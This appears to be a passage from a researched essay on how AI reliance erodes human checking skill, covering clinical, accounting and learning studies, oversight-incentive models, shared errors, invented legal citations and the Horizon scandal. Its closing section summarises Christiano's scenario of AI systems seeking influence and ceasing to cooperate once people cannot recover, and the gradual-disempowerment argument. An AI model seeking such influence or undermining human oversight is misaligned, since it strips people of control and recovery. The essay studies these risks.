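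The Norwegian trial might have missed a loss for other reasons too. It counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial in which much of the extra detection with AI came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, and the habit of looking for these tiny growths may be the first that doctors lose. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, which would have made them unlikely to lose skill by using it.

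The less experienced doctors were still learning, so improvement from practice could have hidden any skill they lost by using AI. Three of them also performed no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues has the same problem. Detection without AI did not decline, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over so long a period anyway, so the study can't show whether they would have improved more if they had not used AI.

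The Norwegian trial is the better of the two main studies, because it was prospective, followed the same doctors through every phase and included more examinations. Its results suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is less likely, but they provide much less evidence about whether doctors who use AI every day still look carefully when the AI is switched off.

### Accountants without their software

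Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a more severe loss of skill among accountants at an IT services firm. For more than a decade, the accounting department had used software, though not AI, to keep track of the firm's fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value over the years. Lenharo reports that when the firm stopped using the software, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

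Rinta-Kahila and colleagues trace the loss to growing complacency. The accountants became less aware of what the software was doing, did less to maintain their competence and examined its output less closely. Workers and managers can both fail to notice this kind of loss because the software keeps producing the accounts. Esko Penttinen told Aalto University that the researchers learned of the problem only through a passing remark by someone at the company.

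The case shows that professionals can lose skills they are still responsible for, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose the firm after hearing that its accountants' skills had declined. The firm's accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and believed that complacency had caught his team off guard (Rinta-Kahila, 2024).

### What confidence can tell us

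In a survey of US health workers that Lenharo cites, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI. The survey is a good measure of worry, but actual loss is harder to study through self-reports because the accountants' experience suggests that people can lose a skill without realising it.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, compared confidence with scored answers. They surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share of participants using AI daily rose from 52 percent in the first survey to 96 percent in the third. Participants also tried four mathematical problems and said whether they would use ChatGPT. Those who used it said whether they thought the answer was right and whether they could prove it.

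Accuracy fell from 95 percent on the easiest problem to 48 percent on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. Fewer people thought they could prove their answer than believed it was right. Confidence in checking difficult answers declined over the study.

The researchers scored the answers, so the gap between belief and accuracy is useful evidence of overconfidence. The decline in confidence is much harder to interpret. People could have been getting worse at checking, or more realistic about how well they could check, which an insurer might even prefer in a handler.

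The study can't show that AI caused either result. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and the group changed from one survey to the next. There was no comparison group without AI, and people generally do worse on harder problems whatever tools they use. To find out whether participants were losing skill, the researchers would have needed to give the same people comparable problems without AI at the beginning and the end.

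### Beginners who learn with AI

Beginners who use AI may finish their work without learning from it. Lenharo describes a 2026 trial at the AI company Anthropic in which Shen and Tamkin tested this. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, with instructions and web access. They also encouraged half of the engineers, chosen at random, to use an AI assistant.

Afterwards, the engineers took a quiz on what they had learned. Those who had used AI averaged 50 percent, and the others 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions that required diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

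Random assignment makes this trial better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies. It shows that people can learn less from a task when AI helps them do it. But the trial covered one short task, with a quiz straight afterwards, so it can't establish whether engineers who use AI for years end up worse at finding bugs. They might fill the gaps in their knowledge later, when the code breaks.

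A larger experiment suggests that the effect depends on how the AI helps. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot that could give them the answers, some with a tutoring version that guided them through the problem, and some without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

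| Type of help | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative differences, so a student who would have scored 60 in the exam without AI would have scored about 50 after practising with the ordinary chatbot. Students who used the tutor avoided this harm, but their much higher practice scores led to no measurable gain in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were very successful. An employer who judges trainees by the work they produce with AI could make the same mistake.

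Some beginners do seem to learn from AI at work. Tsipursky also describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept part of their improvement.

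Tsipursky suggests that feedback may explain the difference. An agent who edits a suggested reply soon sees how the customer reacts, while a student who copies a solution may learn nothing about why it works. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, claims handlers are probably more like the students, because a customer who receives £6,000 by mistake is unlikely to tell them.

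The support study also measured how many issues the agents resolved, but not how well they spotted bad suggestions. A new agent could learn from the AI how to write excellent replies and still accept its mistakes about refund rules, because the agent learned those rules from the AI too.

Evidence from earlier tools is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. People who habitually use satellite navigation, however, tend to have worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years.

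Calculators may be a poor comparison for language models, because a student with a calculator still has to choose the method, while a language model can choose the method, carry it out and write up the answer. Margondai and colleagues consider this a plausible reason why generative AI might do more harm than calculators, but they stress that the evidence is still limited.

### Fewer beginners

Junior staff have traditionally handled the simpler cases, which prepares them to review harder ones. If AI takes over the simple cases, employers have less reason to hire juniors, and people who aren't hired don't get that practice. Tapani Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that future programmers without this hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well, and he expects the same in accounting and law.

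Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

Remote work could explain part of the gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and an employer may hire fewer beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. The gap could have opened even without AI. The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to many of the same occupations, and both could be true. The cause matters less for the supply of future checkers than whether young people are getting the experience somewhere else.

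Any shortage of checkers would appear only after a delay. Suppose an industry has 100 experienced claims handlers. Each year five retire, and five beginners finish five years of training and take their place. If the industry starts hiring 19 percent fewer beginners, the number of experienced handlers stays at 100 for five years. After that, about four qualify each year instead of five. Fifteen years after the cut, the industry has about 90.

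These numbers are only an illustration, because a 19 percent gap in employment isn't the same as a 19 percent cut in hiring. Employers might also train people faster or need fewer checkers. But we can't judge from today's error rates whether the loss of junior jobs is harmless, because today's experienced checkers learned their work before AI took over part of it.

We can't judge how much beginners learn from how many are hired. An insurer that hires fewer trainees but gives each of them hundreds of claims to settle from scratch might produce better checkers than one that hires as many as before and has them approve AI drafts all day.

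### From less practice to missed errors

Studies have tested parts of the link between less practice and weaker error detection, but none of them tests the whole link for AI. Experiments on skill decay show that people get worse at a task when they stop doing it. Most of these experiments involve a complete break from the task, while a claims handler who reviews AI drafts still sees claims every day.

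For beginners, Shen and Tamkin's trial comes closest to measuring checking skill, because it tested how well people diagnosed errors after learning with or without AI. For experienced staff, the colonoscopy studies come closest. They measured whether doctors could find growths without AI, the skill they need when the system is down, but not whether the doctors had become worse at noticing growths that the AI had failed to mark.

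People's ability to find errors on their own can differ a great deal from their ability to find them while using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median hit rate was 71 percent working alone and 39 percent with the AI's prompts. The readers evidently had more skill than they used while the AI was on.

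A direct test would compare equally experienced handlers after one group had spent a year reviewing AI drafts and the other had spent it settling claims from scratch. Both groups would take the seeded-error test from the example of the three handlers, which separates misplaced trust from lost skill.

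## Why organisations let their checking capacity decline

An insurer could keep its claims handlers' skills up by having them settle some claims without the AI. The AI would have settled most of those claims faster and just as well, so this costs money every week, while the benefit comes only when the AI fails. Managers who understand this trade-off may still let the skill decline. The argument that they will rests mainly on economic models, most of which are supported by little data.

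### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Its checking capacity is its ability to detect a specified kind of error without that checker. Gan and Gan assume that people and the checker supply independent evidence, in which case the squares of their sensitivities add up:

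(d′ of people using the checker)² = (d′ of untrained people)² + skill + (d′ of the checker alone)²

"Skill" here means the amount that training and practice add to people's squared d′. When the checker stops working, its term drops out. Gan and Gan also fix the false-alarm rate, at 5 percent in their illustration, because a reviewer could otherwise catch every error by flagging everything. The hit rate is then Φ(d′ − 1.645).

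Once people and the checker together catch nearly everything, extra skill has little left to improve. Suppose untrained people have a squared d′ of 0.25, the value Gan and Gan use. Raising skill from 1 to 2 then has these effects:

| Checker's own d′² | Errors caught at skill 1 | Errors caught at skill 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (out of service) | 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| 2.25 | 59% | 68% | 9 points |
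| 16 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

With the strongest checker, the extra skill adds almost nothing on an ordinary day, but it would still add 14 points in an outage.

In the full model, the organisation loses 15 percent of its skill each period. It can replace the lost skill by leaving some routine work to people or by running separate training, and it chooses the mix that minimises the long-run cost of practice, training and missed errors. It bears all the harm from those errors and knows that skill fades, so complacency can't explain its choices. The checker is out of service a fifth of the time, and each interruption lasts about eight periods on average.

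The table shows simulated outcomes when the checker fails after a long spell of working normally. Gan and Gan chose the settings for illustration instead of estimating them from a real organisation.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
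| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives up routine practice altogether. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, not much more than the 12.6 percent that untrained people would catch.

Even so, the best checker reduces the total number of missed errors. The organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors overall, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest. It misses more during interruptions (41.3 percent against 23.0 percent), but most errors occur while the checker is working.

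Those averages assume that errors are equally common at all times. Gan and Gan point out that a change to a computer system might disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time. By their figures, the best checker would lose its advantage if errors were about 2.7 times as common during interruptions. An organisation that expected this would probably keep more skill, however.

A better checker makes human skill less valuable at every level of evidence if the allowed false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 percent. Under a stricter limit, the combined evidence may be too weak to justify many flags. A better checker can then make skill more valuable by bringing more cases close to the threshold for flagging. This happens only where people and the checker together catch fewer than half of errors, so it's unlikely to matter for a good AI tool.

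A more important exception is a tool that helps experts more than beginners. A program that finds every mention of water in a 200-page file is most useful to a handler who can interpret the results, so an insurer that bought one might have more reason to train people. The sum of squares also overstates detection when people and the checker tend to miss the same errors.

Gan and Gan acknowledge that no existing study tests the whole mechanism. The colonoscopy and pilot studies concern the skill of people who routinely use automation, but they don't show whether a better tool leads managers to cut back on practice.

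### Why retraining comes too late

An organisation might plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails. In the simulation this plan works fairly well, because new training takes effect in the next period. Most real training takes longer, and people keep losing skill in the meantime.

Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target. It loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps four periods later. If it begins with exactly 1, it has 0.90 in the next period, then 0.81 and 0.729, so it misses its target three times before the training counts. To stay at or above 1 throughout, it needs

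starting skill = required skill / (share that survives each period)^(periods before training counts − 1)

which is 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. If training took twelve periods to count, the organisation would have to start with about 3.2.

An organisation needs a smaller reserve of skilled checkers if the interruption is short, if trainees are already due to qualify, or if people regain skill by doing the work manually during the interruption. But training that starts only after a failure can't improve the decisions people make before it takes effect.

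The incentive to train is also weaker before a failure than during one. With the intermediate checker, Gan and Gan value a first unit of skill at 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed, because one interrupted period is likely to lead to another. An organisation that follows this incentive trains more after the checker fails, which is too late for the first few decisions.

### The price of staying alert

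An insurer also has to persuade skilled handlers to read carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case.

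In a simplified version, the AI gets a share p of drafts wrong. A handler who reads carefully catches a share q of those errors, at a cost c in time and tedium, and a handler who approves everything unread catches none. The employer can't see how carefully anyone reads, so it pays a bonus for each draft that turns out to be correct. Careful reading raises the chance of a correct result by only p × q, so it is worth the handler's trouble only if

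bonus ≥ c / (p × q)

Suppose careful reading costs the handler the equivalent of £2 a draft and catches 90 percent of errors. If the organisation pays a bonus for each error caught, the bonus needed to make careful reading worthwhile grows tenfold whenever the AI's error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level.

| Share of drafts wrong | Bonus needed for each correct draft | Total bonuses for each error caught |
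|---|---|---|
| 10% | £22 | about £240 |
| 1% | £222 | about £25,000 |
| 0.1% | £2,222 | about £2.5 million |

The figures in the last column rise so quickly because the insurer pays the bonus on nearly every draft, including all those the AI got right. If the insurer could observe careful reading and pay £2 for it directly, each error caught would cost £222 when 1 percent of drafts are wrong. Even this cost would rise tenfold if errors became a tenth as common.

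No insurer would pay £2,222 a draft. According to Wharton, firms may instead limit their use of AI, rely on it completely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. An insurer that relies completely on AI might still keep a handler in the process for appearance's sake, but the handler would have no financial reason to read the drafts.

Yin and colleagues show that no payment scheme based only on accuracy avoids the problem entirely, but a complicated scheme might be much cheaper than a flat bonus. If workers care only about their average pay, the proven lower bound on the cost of such schemes grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. As the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 percent, this lower bound triples, while the flat bonus grows a hundredfold.

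The proof also assumes that pay can't fall below zero. An employer could cheaply motivate careful reading with a £222 fine for each missed error, since a careful handler would rarely pay it. But few people would take the job. Yin and colleagues propose bonuses for catching seeded errors, because the employer can decide how many to plant, however good the AI becomes.

The workers in these models care about money and effort but not about doing the job properly, whereas many real handlers do. There is some experimental evidence that effort falls anyway. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, and some recruiters received AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Those with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept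 the AI's choice automatically.

Random assignment makes the study good evidence that better AI can reduce human effort. It doesn't show whether the recruiters deliberately made less effort or stopped paying attention without meaning to. Higher pay would probably help more if the neglect was deliberate.

### When other people bear the cost

Gan and Gan's main illustration is generous to managers because it assumes that their organisation bears all the harm from its mistakes. When a hospital misses a tumour, however, the patient suffers most of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, it catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent.

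Rival employers can also gain the benefits of training. An insurer may spend years teaching a claims handler to recognise slow leaks, and then a rival may hire that handler. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that competitive firms won't pay to teach skills that are equally useful to other employers, because a trained worker can demand the full value of the skill from any of them.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, apply this idea to AI. In their model, the AI does better than the worker whenever it functions, and the worker takes over when it fails. Giving the worker more of the task therefore reduces output now but builds skill for later. Singh and colleagues assume that workers lose skill when they leave the task to a functioning AI, and learn most when they are involved and the AI sometimes fails. To keep a worker's skill steady, the firm has to involve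 the worker in this share of the work:

γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is how often the AI fails, γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast people learn. With the values Singh and colleagues use in their illustrations (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the share is 86 percent when the AI fails 10 percent of the time and 98 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. A firm with no rivals has less reason to keep a skill it will rarely need, so it involves workers less as the AI becomes more reliable, even though keeping the skill would require involving them more.

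*The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the formula to radiology and finds that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from AI. It also finds that the required share rises as the AI improves, even if people learn something from checking correct output, as long as they learn less from it than from dealing with a failure.

But if checking correct output teaches half as much, the share in the example above rises only from 52 to 54 percent. The alarming figures therefore depend on assuming that people learn almost nothing from reviewing correct output, which is plausible only if they barely read it.

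Singh and colleagues find that firms involve workers even less when workers can change jobs, provided the workers don't care much about the skills a job teaches. If workers care a great deal, firms may compete for them by offering more practice. Firms tend to offer it to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because those people gain the most in future pay and the firm loses the least output while they practise. A firm with no rivals would instead concentrate practice on its least skilled workers. One firm can also train people while an otherwise identical rival mostly hires them.

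Singh and colleagues assume that firms can't attract workers by offering higher wages, though a numerical check suggests that their main results hold without this assumption. They cite the colonoscopy study and experiments on learning with AI as evidence that skill fades, and a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. But they have no data on whether firms train fewer checkers because they fear losing them.

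### Knowledge that nobody's budget covers

A handler who investigates a claim learns things that are useful to other handlers and other firms. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens when people stop making that effort. In its model, a good decision combines general knowledge, which a whole community shares, with knowledge of the particular case. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026), a summary from the MIT centre that issued the paper, gives the example of an investor, who needs to know both how shares and bonds work and how much risk they personally can tolerate.

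People usually learn about a particular case and about the wider field at the same time. A claims handler who phones a plumber to settle one claim may discover that a new type of pipe joint tends to drip for months. Colleagues hear about it, and eventually it reaches training manuals across the industry. If the AI supplies a good answer about the claim, the handler has less reason to phone, and nobody learns about the joint.

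Each handler loses very little by not phoning, because most of the benefit would have gone to others. Over time, though, shared knowledge shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if people cut their effort sharply in response to good advice, and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. People can then make worse decisions than they would with a less accurate AI.

The result is theoretical, and the working paper had not been peer reviewed when MIT released it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI advice, although the collapse depends on it. The critique also questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption seems too strong for insurance, where a program might find the faulty joint by comparing thousands of claims that no single handler would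 see together.

The available data are partial. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 percent drop in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The drop fits the model, but programmers who post less in public don't necessarily know less.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that in the model, each generation consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. In real workplaces, older handlers can pass on what they know. This should slow the loss of skill, but it helps less if firms hire few beginners for them to teach.

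Stone Center describes a drastic remedy, which is to ban AI agents until knowledge recovers and then permanently cap their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible. Acemoglu and colleagues agree with their critics on a more practical measure, finding better ways to collect and share what people learn. In the model, this always makes people better off and the collapse less likely.

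A single shared AI may be a poor way to pool people's beliefs. In another theoretical paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that do this and feed the results back to people. In their model, replacing several specialised systems with one global system leaves people worse informed about at least one subject.

### When letting a skill go is the right choice

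Not every organisation needs to preserve every skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation that loses nearly all its checking skill misses far fewer errors overall than the one that keeps everybody in practice. If the miss rates for working and interrupted periods stayed the same, the best checker would have to be out of service about 40 percent of the time before the weakest one performed as well overall, and few firms would keep buying a tool that unreliable.

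Gan and Gan also say that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has other protection, such as the ability to suspend the work, delay a decision safely, bring in outside experts in time or use another check that supplies enough information. An insurer can often hold a £6,000 payment for a kitchen floor until its AI judge is working again. An emergency department can't postpone reading a scan for a week, so it needs people who can read scans unaided.

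Accepting more false alarms can help as well. When the best checker fails, the staff who use it catch 21.5 percent of errors if they flag 5 percent of correct work, and 50.6 percent if they flag 20 percent. The higher rate might suit an insurer that can hold back doubtful payments, though its handlers would have about four times as many false alarms to sort out.

A modest reserve of skill may be affordable even where these alternatives are poor. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always being able to catch at least half of errors without the checker. With the two weaker checkers, this costs nothing extra because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the combined cost of errors, practice and training by about 15 percent, but the total is still less than half of the total with the weakest checker. A manager who only minimises expected cost wouldn't spend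 the extra 15 percent, so someone has to decide that the protection is worth it.

To suspend work or call in experts, an organisation must also know that the checker has failed. Gan and Gan's calculations start from an interruption that the organisation has recognised. If nobody notices a faulty update, the insurer has no reason to hold any payments. A handler who still knows what "dripping for months" means might notice the problem, but only if the insurer has kept such a person and they still read the files.

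## How shared errors and weak checking combine

An insurer's error log contains only the errors that somebody caught. Suppose its model drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. If the handlers catch 90 percent of the errors, the log lists 18 errors, and 2 wrong decisions go out. If the handlers become less attentive and catch only 45 percent, the log lists 9 errors, and 11 wrong decisions go out. A manager who reads the log will think the model now makes half as many mistakes, and may give each handler more files, which would lower the catch rate again.

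The missed errors can also distort later tests. The insurer might test its next model against past decisions that handlers approved or corrected. After the second batch, 11 of those 1,000 decisions are wrong. A new model that repeats all 20 of the old one's mistakes will match 991 decisions, including the 11 wrong ones. A model that makes no mistakes will match only 989, so the insurer would prefer the flawed one. The flawed model will score higher whenever reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors.

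These steps form a loop, but the evidence for its links varies a great deal.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors stay out of the record | Observed | Screening specialists' missed cancers could be counted only because researchers had planted them |
| A clean record makes people expect correct work | Observed in the laboratory | Searchers became less ready to report a target when targets were rare |
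| People who expect correct work check less | Observed | Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on résumés than those with the worse one |
| Less checking erodes skill | Observed in one study but not in another | Detection without AI fell in the Polish colonoscopy study and held up in the Norwegian trial |
| Managers keep fewer skilled checkers | Modelled | Gan and Gan's simulation |
| Missed errors enter the reference data | Conjectured for offices | A few court cases come close |

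No study has followed the whole loop in a real organisation. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, connect misplaced trust, passive review and loss of skill across fields from healthcare to defence, but they offer their model of how these interact as a basis for future tests. They also describe an opposing effect, in which people who see an AI fail conspicuously once may reject it even if it is usually accurate. An embarrassed insurer would probably check more for a while, but only after a visible error.

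A loop like this can level off. Suppose a staffing change lowers the catch rate by 10 percentage points, and managers then cut checking because the log shows fewer errors, lowering the catch rate by another 5 points. If each round has half the effect of the one before, the total fall approaches 20 points. If the effect doesn't shrink, the catch rate keeps falling until there is hardly any checking left. Nobody has measured which case is closer to what happens in practice.

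### One discovery can be enough

If a hundred insurers share a mistake, only one of them has to find it. This is probably the best reason to think that shared errors won't last long. If each of n organisations has an independent chance p of noticing the error in a given month, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses a 2 percent chance per month. The last column assumes that the hundred insurers each make 40 wrong decisions a month until somebody notices.

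| Who can notice the error | Chance within a month | Chance within a year | Average number of wrong decisions before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 insurers, independently | 87% | over 99.9% | about 4,600 |
| Only the ten that still check unaided | 18% | 91% | about 22,000 |
| All 100, using the same AI checker | 2% | 22% | 200,000 |

The last row counts the hundred insurers as one observer, though in practice they would count as slightly more because their files and staff differ. The middle row is fairly reassuring, since even ten independent checkers would probably find the error within a year. But by then it would have done nearly five times as much damage as with a hundred checkers.

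The 87 percent figure also depends on every shared error being equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that each insurer has a 3.9 percent chance per month of noticing any given error in one half and a 0.1 percent chance for any in the other half, so the average is still 2 percent. The chance that at least one of the hundred insurers notices a given error in the first month then drops to 54 percent. After a year, about 30 percent of the harder errors would still be undiscovered. Eckhardt and Lee's point about case difficulty therefore applies to whole organisations too.

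Finding the error doesn't help other insurers unless the finder reports it. A handler who spots a misread plumber's note may correct that claim and move on, without knowing whether the model has a general fault or the file was just odd. The insurer also has no obvious reason to tell its rivals. If only half of discoveries reach the supplier, its monthly chance of hearing about the error falls from 87 to 63 percent with a hundred independent insurers, and from 18 to about 10 percent with ten.

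Having many people find an error can make up for unreliable reporting, but not for a supplier that rejects every report for the same reason. If there is a 30 percent chance that the supplier will blame its customers no matter who complains, the chance of a correction is at most 70 percent.

The supplier must also be able to correct the error everywhere. When a model runs on the supplier's own computers, one change can reach every customer, which is why Hedden and Raghavan think a shared algorithm may be easier to fix. Copies that firms have downloaded keep the fault until each firm replaces them. Either way, someone still has to reopen the claims that insurers settled wrongly.

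### When everyone needs help at once

When a widely used AI service goes down, everybody notices immediately, so extra observers add nothing. But every organisation may need the same few experts on the same day.

Suppose 100 hospitals share ten specialists, and each specialist takes two days to restore one hospital. A hospital that fails alone is working again in two days. If all of them fail together, the specialists can restore ten every two days, so the average hospital waits 11 days and the last ones wait 20. If five of the specialists have retired without being replaced, the average wait is 21 days and the longest is 40. Each hospital could have tested its recovery plan beforehand and found that it worked, because these delays arise only when many hospitals fail at once.

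Recovery is much faster if one repair fixes everything, as when a supplier restarts its own data centre. In 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after about 80 minutes, but staff had to restart many of the affected computers by hand, and some organisations took days to recover.

When many organisations lose the same AI service at once, there may be too few people who can do the work without it. A hospital could plan to borrow radiologists from its neighbour, but the neighbour will need them itself if it has lost the same service. Employers have already had reasons to let the number of such staff fall.

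A few independent checkers, wherever they work, can expose a shared error for everyone, but when an outage hits a hundred hospitals, each one needs enough skill of its own to stay open or a safe way to stop.

### Invented cases in court

Courts have repeatedly had to catch AI errors in lawyers' filings. A chatbot asked for legal precedents may produce a convincing citation to a nonexistent case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, so it had tripled in less than ten months.

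Courts are well placed to catch these errors. The opposing side wants to win, so it has a reason to look up the cases, and both it and the judge can use law reports that the chatbot didn't write. An invented case is also easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing.

A Louisiana case from May 2026 shows the value of an outside check. A lawyer drafted a brief with Claude, and a clerk found made-up quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the quotations and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge then compared the brief with the original rulings and found seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings or misrepresented them.

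However, the courts also show that finding a fault doesn't always eliminate it. In June 2023 a New York court fined lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a widely reported case about invented citations. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving a lawyer then rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The same fault produces a different false case each time, so somebody has to catch each one separately. Specialist tools have reduced the problem without ending it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that look up documents before answering still invented or misstated information 17 to 33 percent of the time.

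Some of the checkers now use AI too. A federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and quoted invented passages of legislation. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeal court vacated the judge's injunction in October 2026 and moved the case to another judge. Charlotin also lists a Georgia case in which both the prosecutor and the judge appear as AI users, and a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because the award relied on nonexistent authorities.

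Those rulings are the closest known examples of AI errors entering the reference material, since lawyers and judges rely on earlier decisions. In each case a higher or supervising court corrected the result, but we would not know about any similar rulings that nobody challenged.

We can learn little about AI monoculture from the database. Of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer, only 117 name the tool, so we can't work out how many of the errors came from the same model. If errors are shared, different lawyers should receive the same wrong answer, but the entries don't show this happening. We also can't calculate the courts' miss rate from the count, because nobody knows how many bad citations went unnoticed. Part of the increase in the count may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully.

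### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software could make a branch appear short of money. The Post Office generally held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible, and many paid the supposed losses themselves. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

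Subpostmasters noticed the problem early and kept reporting it. Alan Bates began questioning the figures for his branch in 2000, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble, which made it harder for those affected to find one another. Subpostmasters also couldn't see the technical records that might have proved them right, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

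Overcoming this took a group action by 555 claimants. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England and Wales in 2024, 25 years after the system was introduced.

If a shared fault only had to be noticed once to be fixed, the Horizon faults would have been short-lived, because hundreds of people noticed them. But the Post Office rejected their reports for the same reason: it believed the system was sound and the subpostmasters were careless or dishonest. It received the complaints, controlled much of the evidence and had a great deal to lose by admitting the fault. An AI supplier in that position could be tempted to do the same.

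Horizon is poor evidence about AI monoculture, though. It was conventional accounting software in a single organisation, so we can't tell from it whether different firms' AI models make the same mistakes. The subpostmasters also hadn't become inattentive or lost their skill, and they noticed the missing money because they had to cover it themselves.

### How far this could lead

Horizon ruined many lives but didn't threaten society as a whole. Some researchers think automation failures eventually could. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a society so dependent on automation that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". In his scenario, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems fail. Those failures expose other systems to conditions that were absent from their training, so they fail too, and frightened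 people add to the disorder. Christiano doubted that people could cope unaided unless they had already made a large and possibly expensive effort to depend less on machines.

Shared errors and lost skill could contribute to such a collapse, but Christiano's scenario also requires AI systems that seek influence for themselves and stop cooperating once people can no longer recover. Without such systems, a cascade could still do enormous damage, but no AI would be working to stop people from rebuilding. In a comment below the post, Christiano said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

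One of his warnings also applies to ordinary errors. If people fix small failures promptly, they may never see the medium-sized ones that would persuade them to pay for better protection. Good error correction could therefore give them the same false comfort as a log with many gaps.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower loss of control that could happen without power-seeking AI or a sudden breakdown. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this reason weakens if AI can supply these more cheaply. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely even before the AI is good enough.

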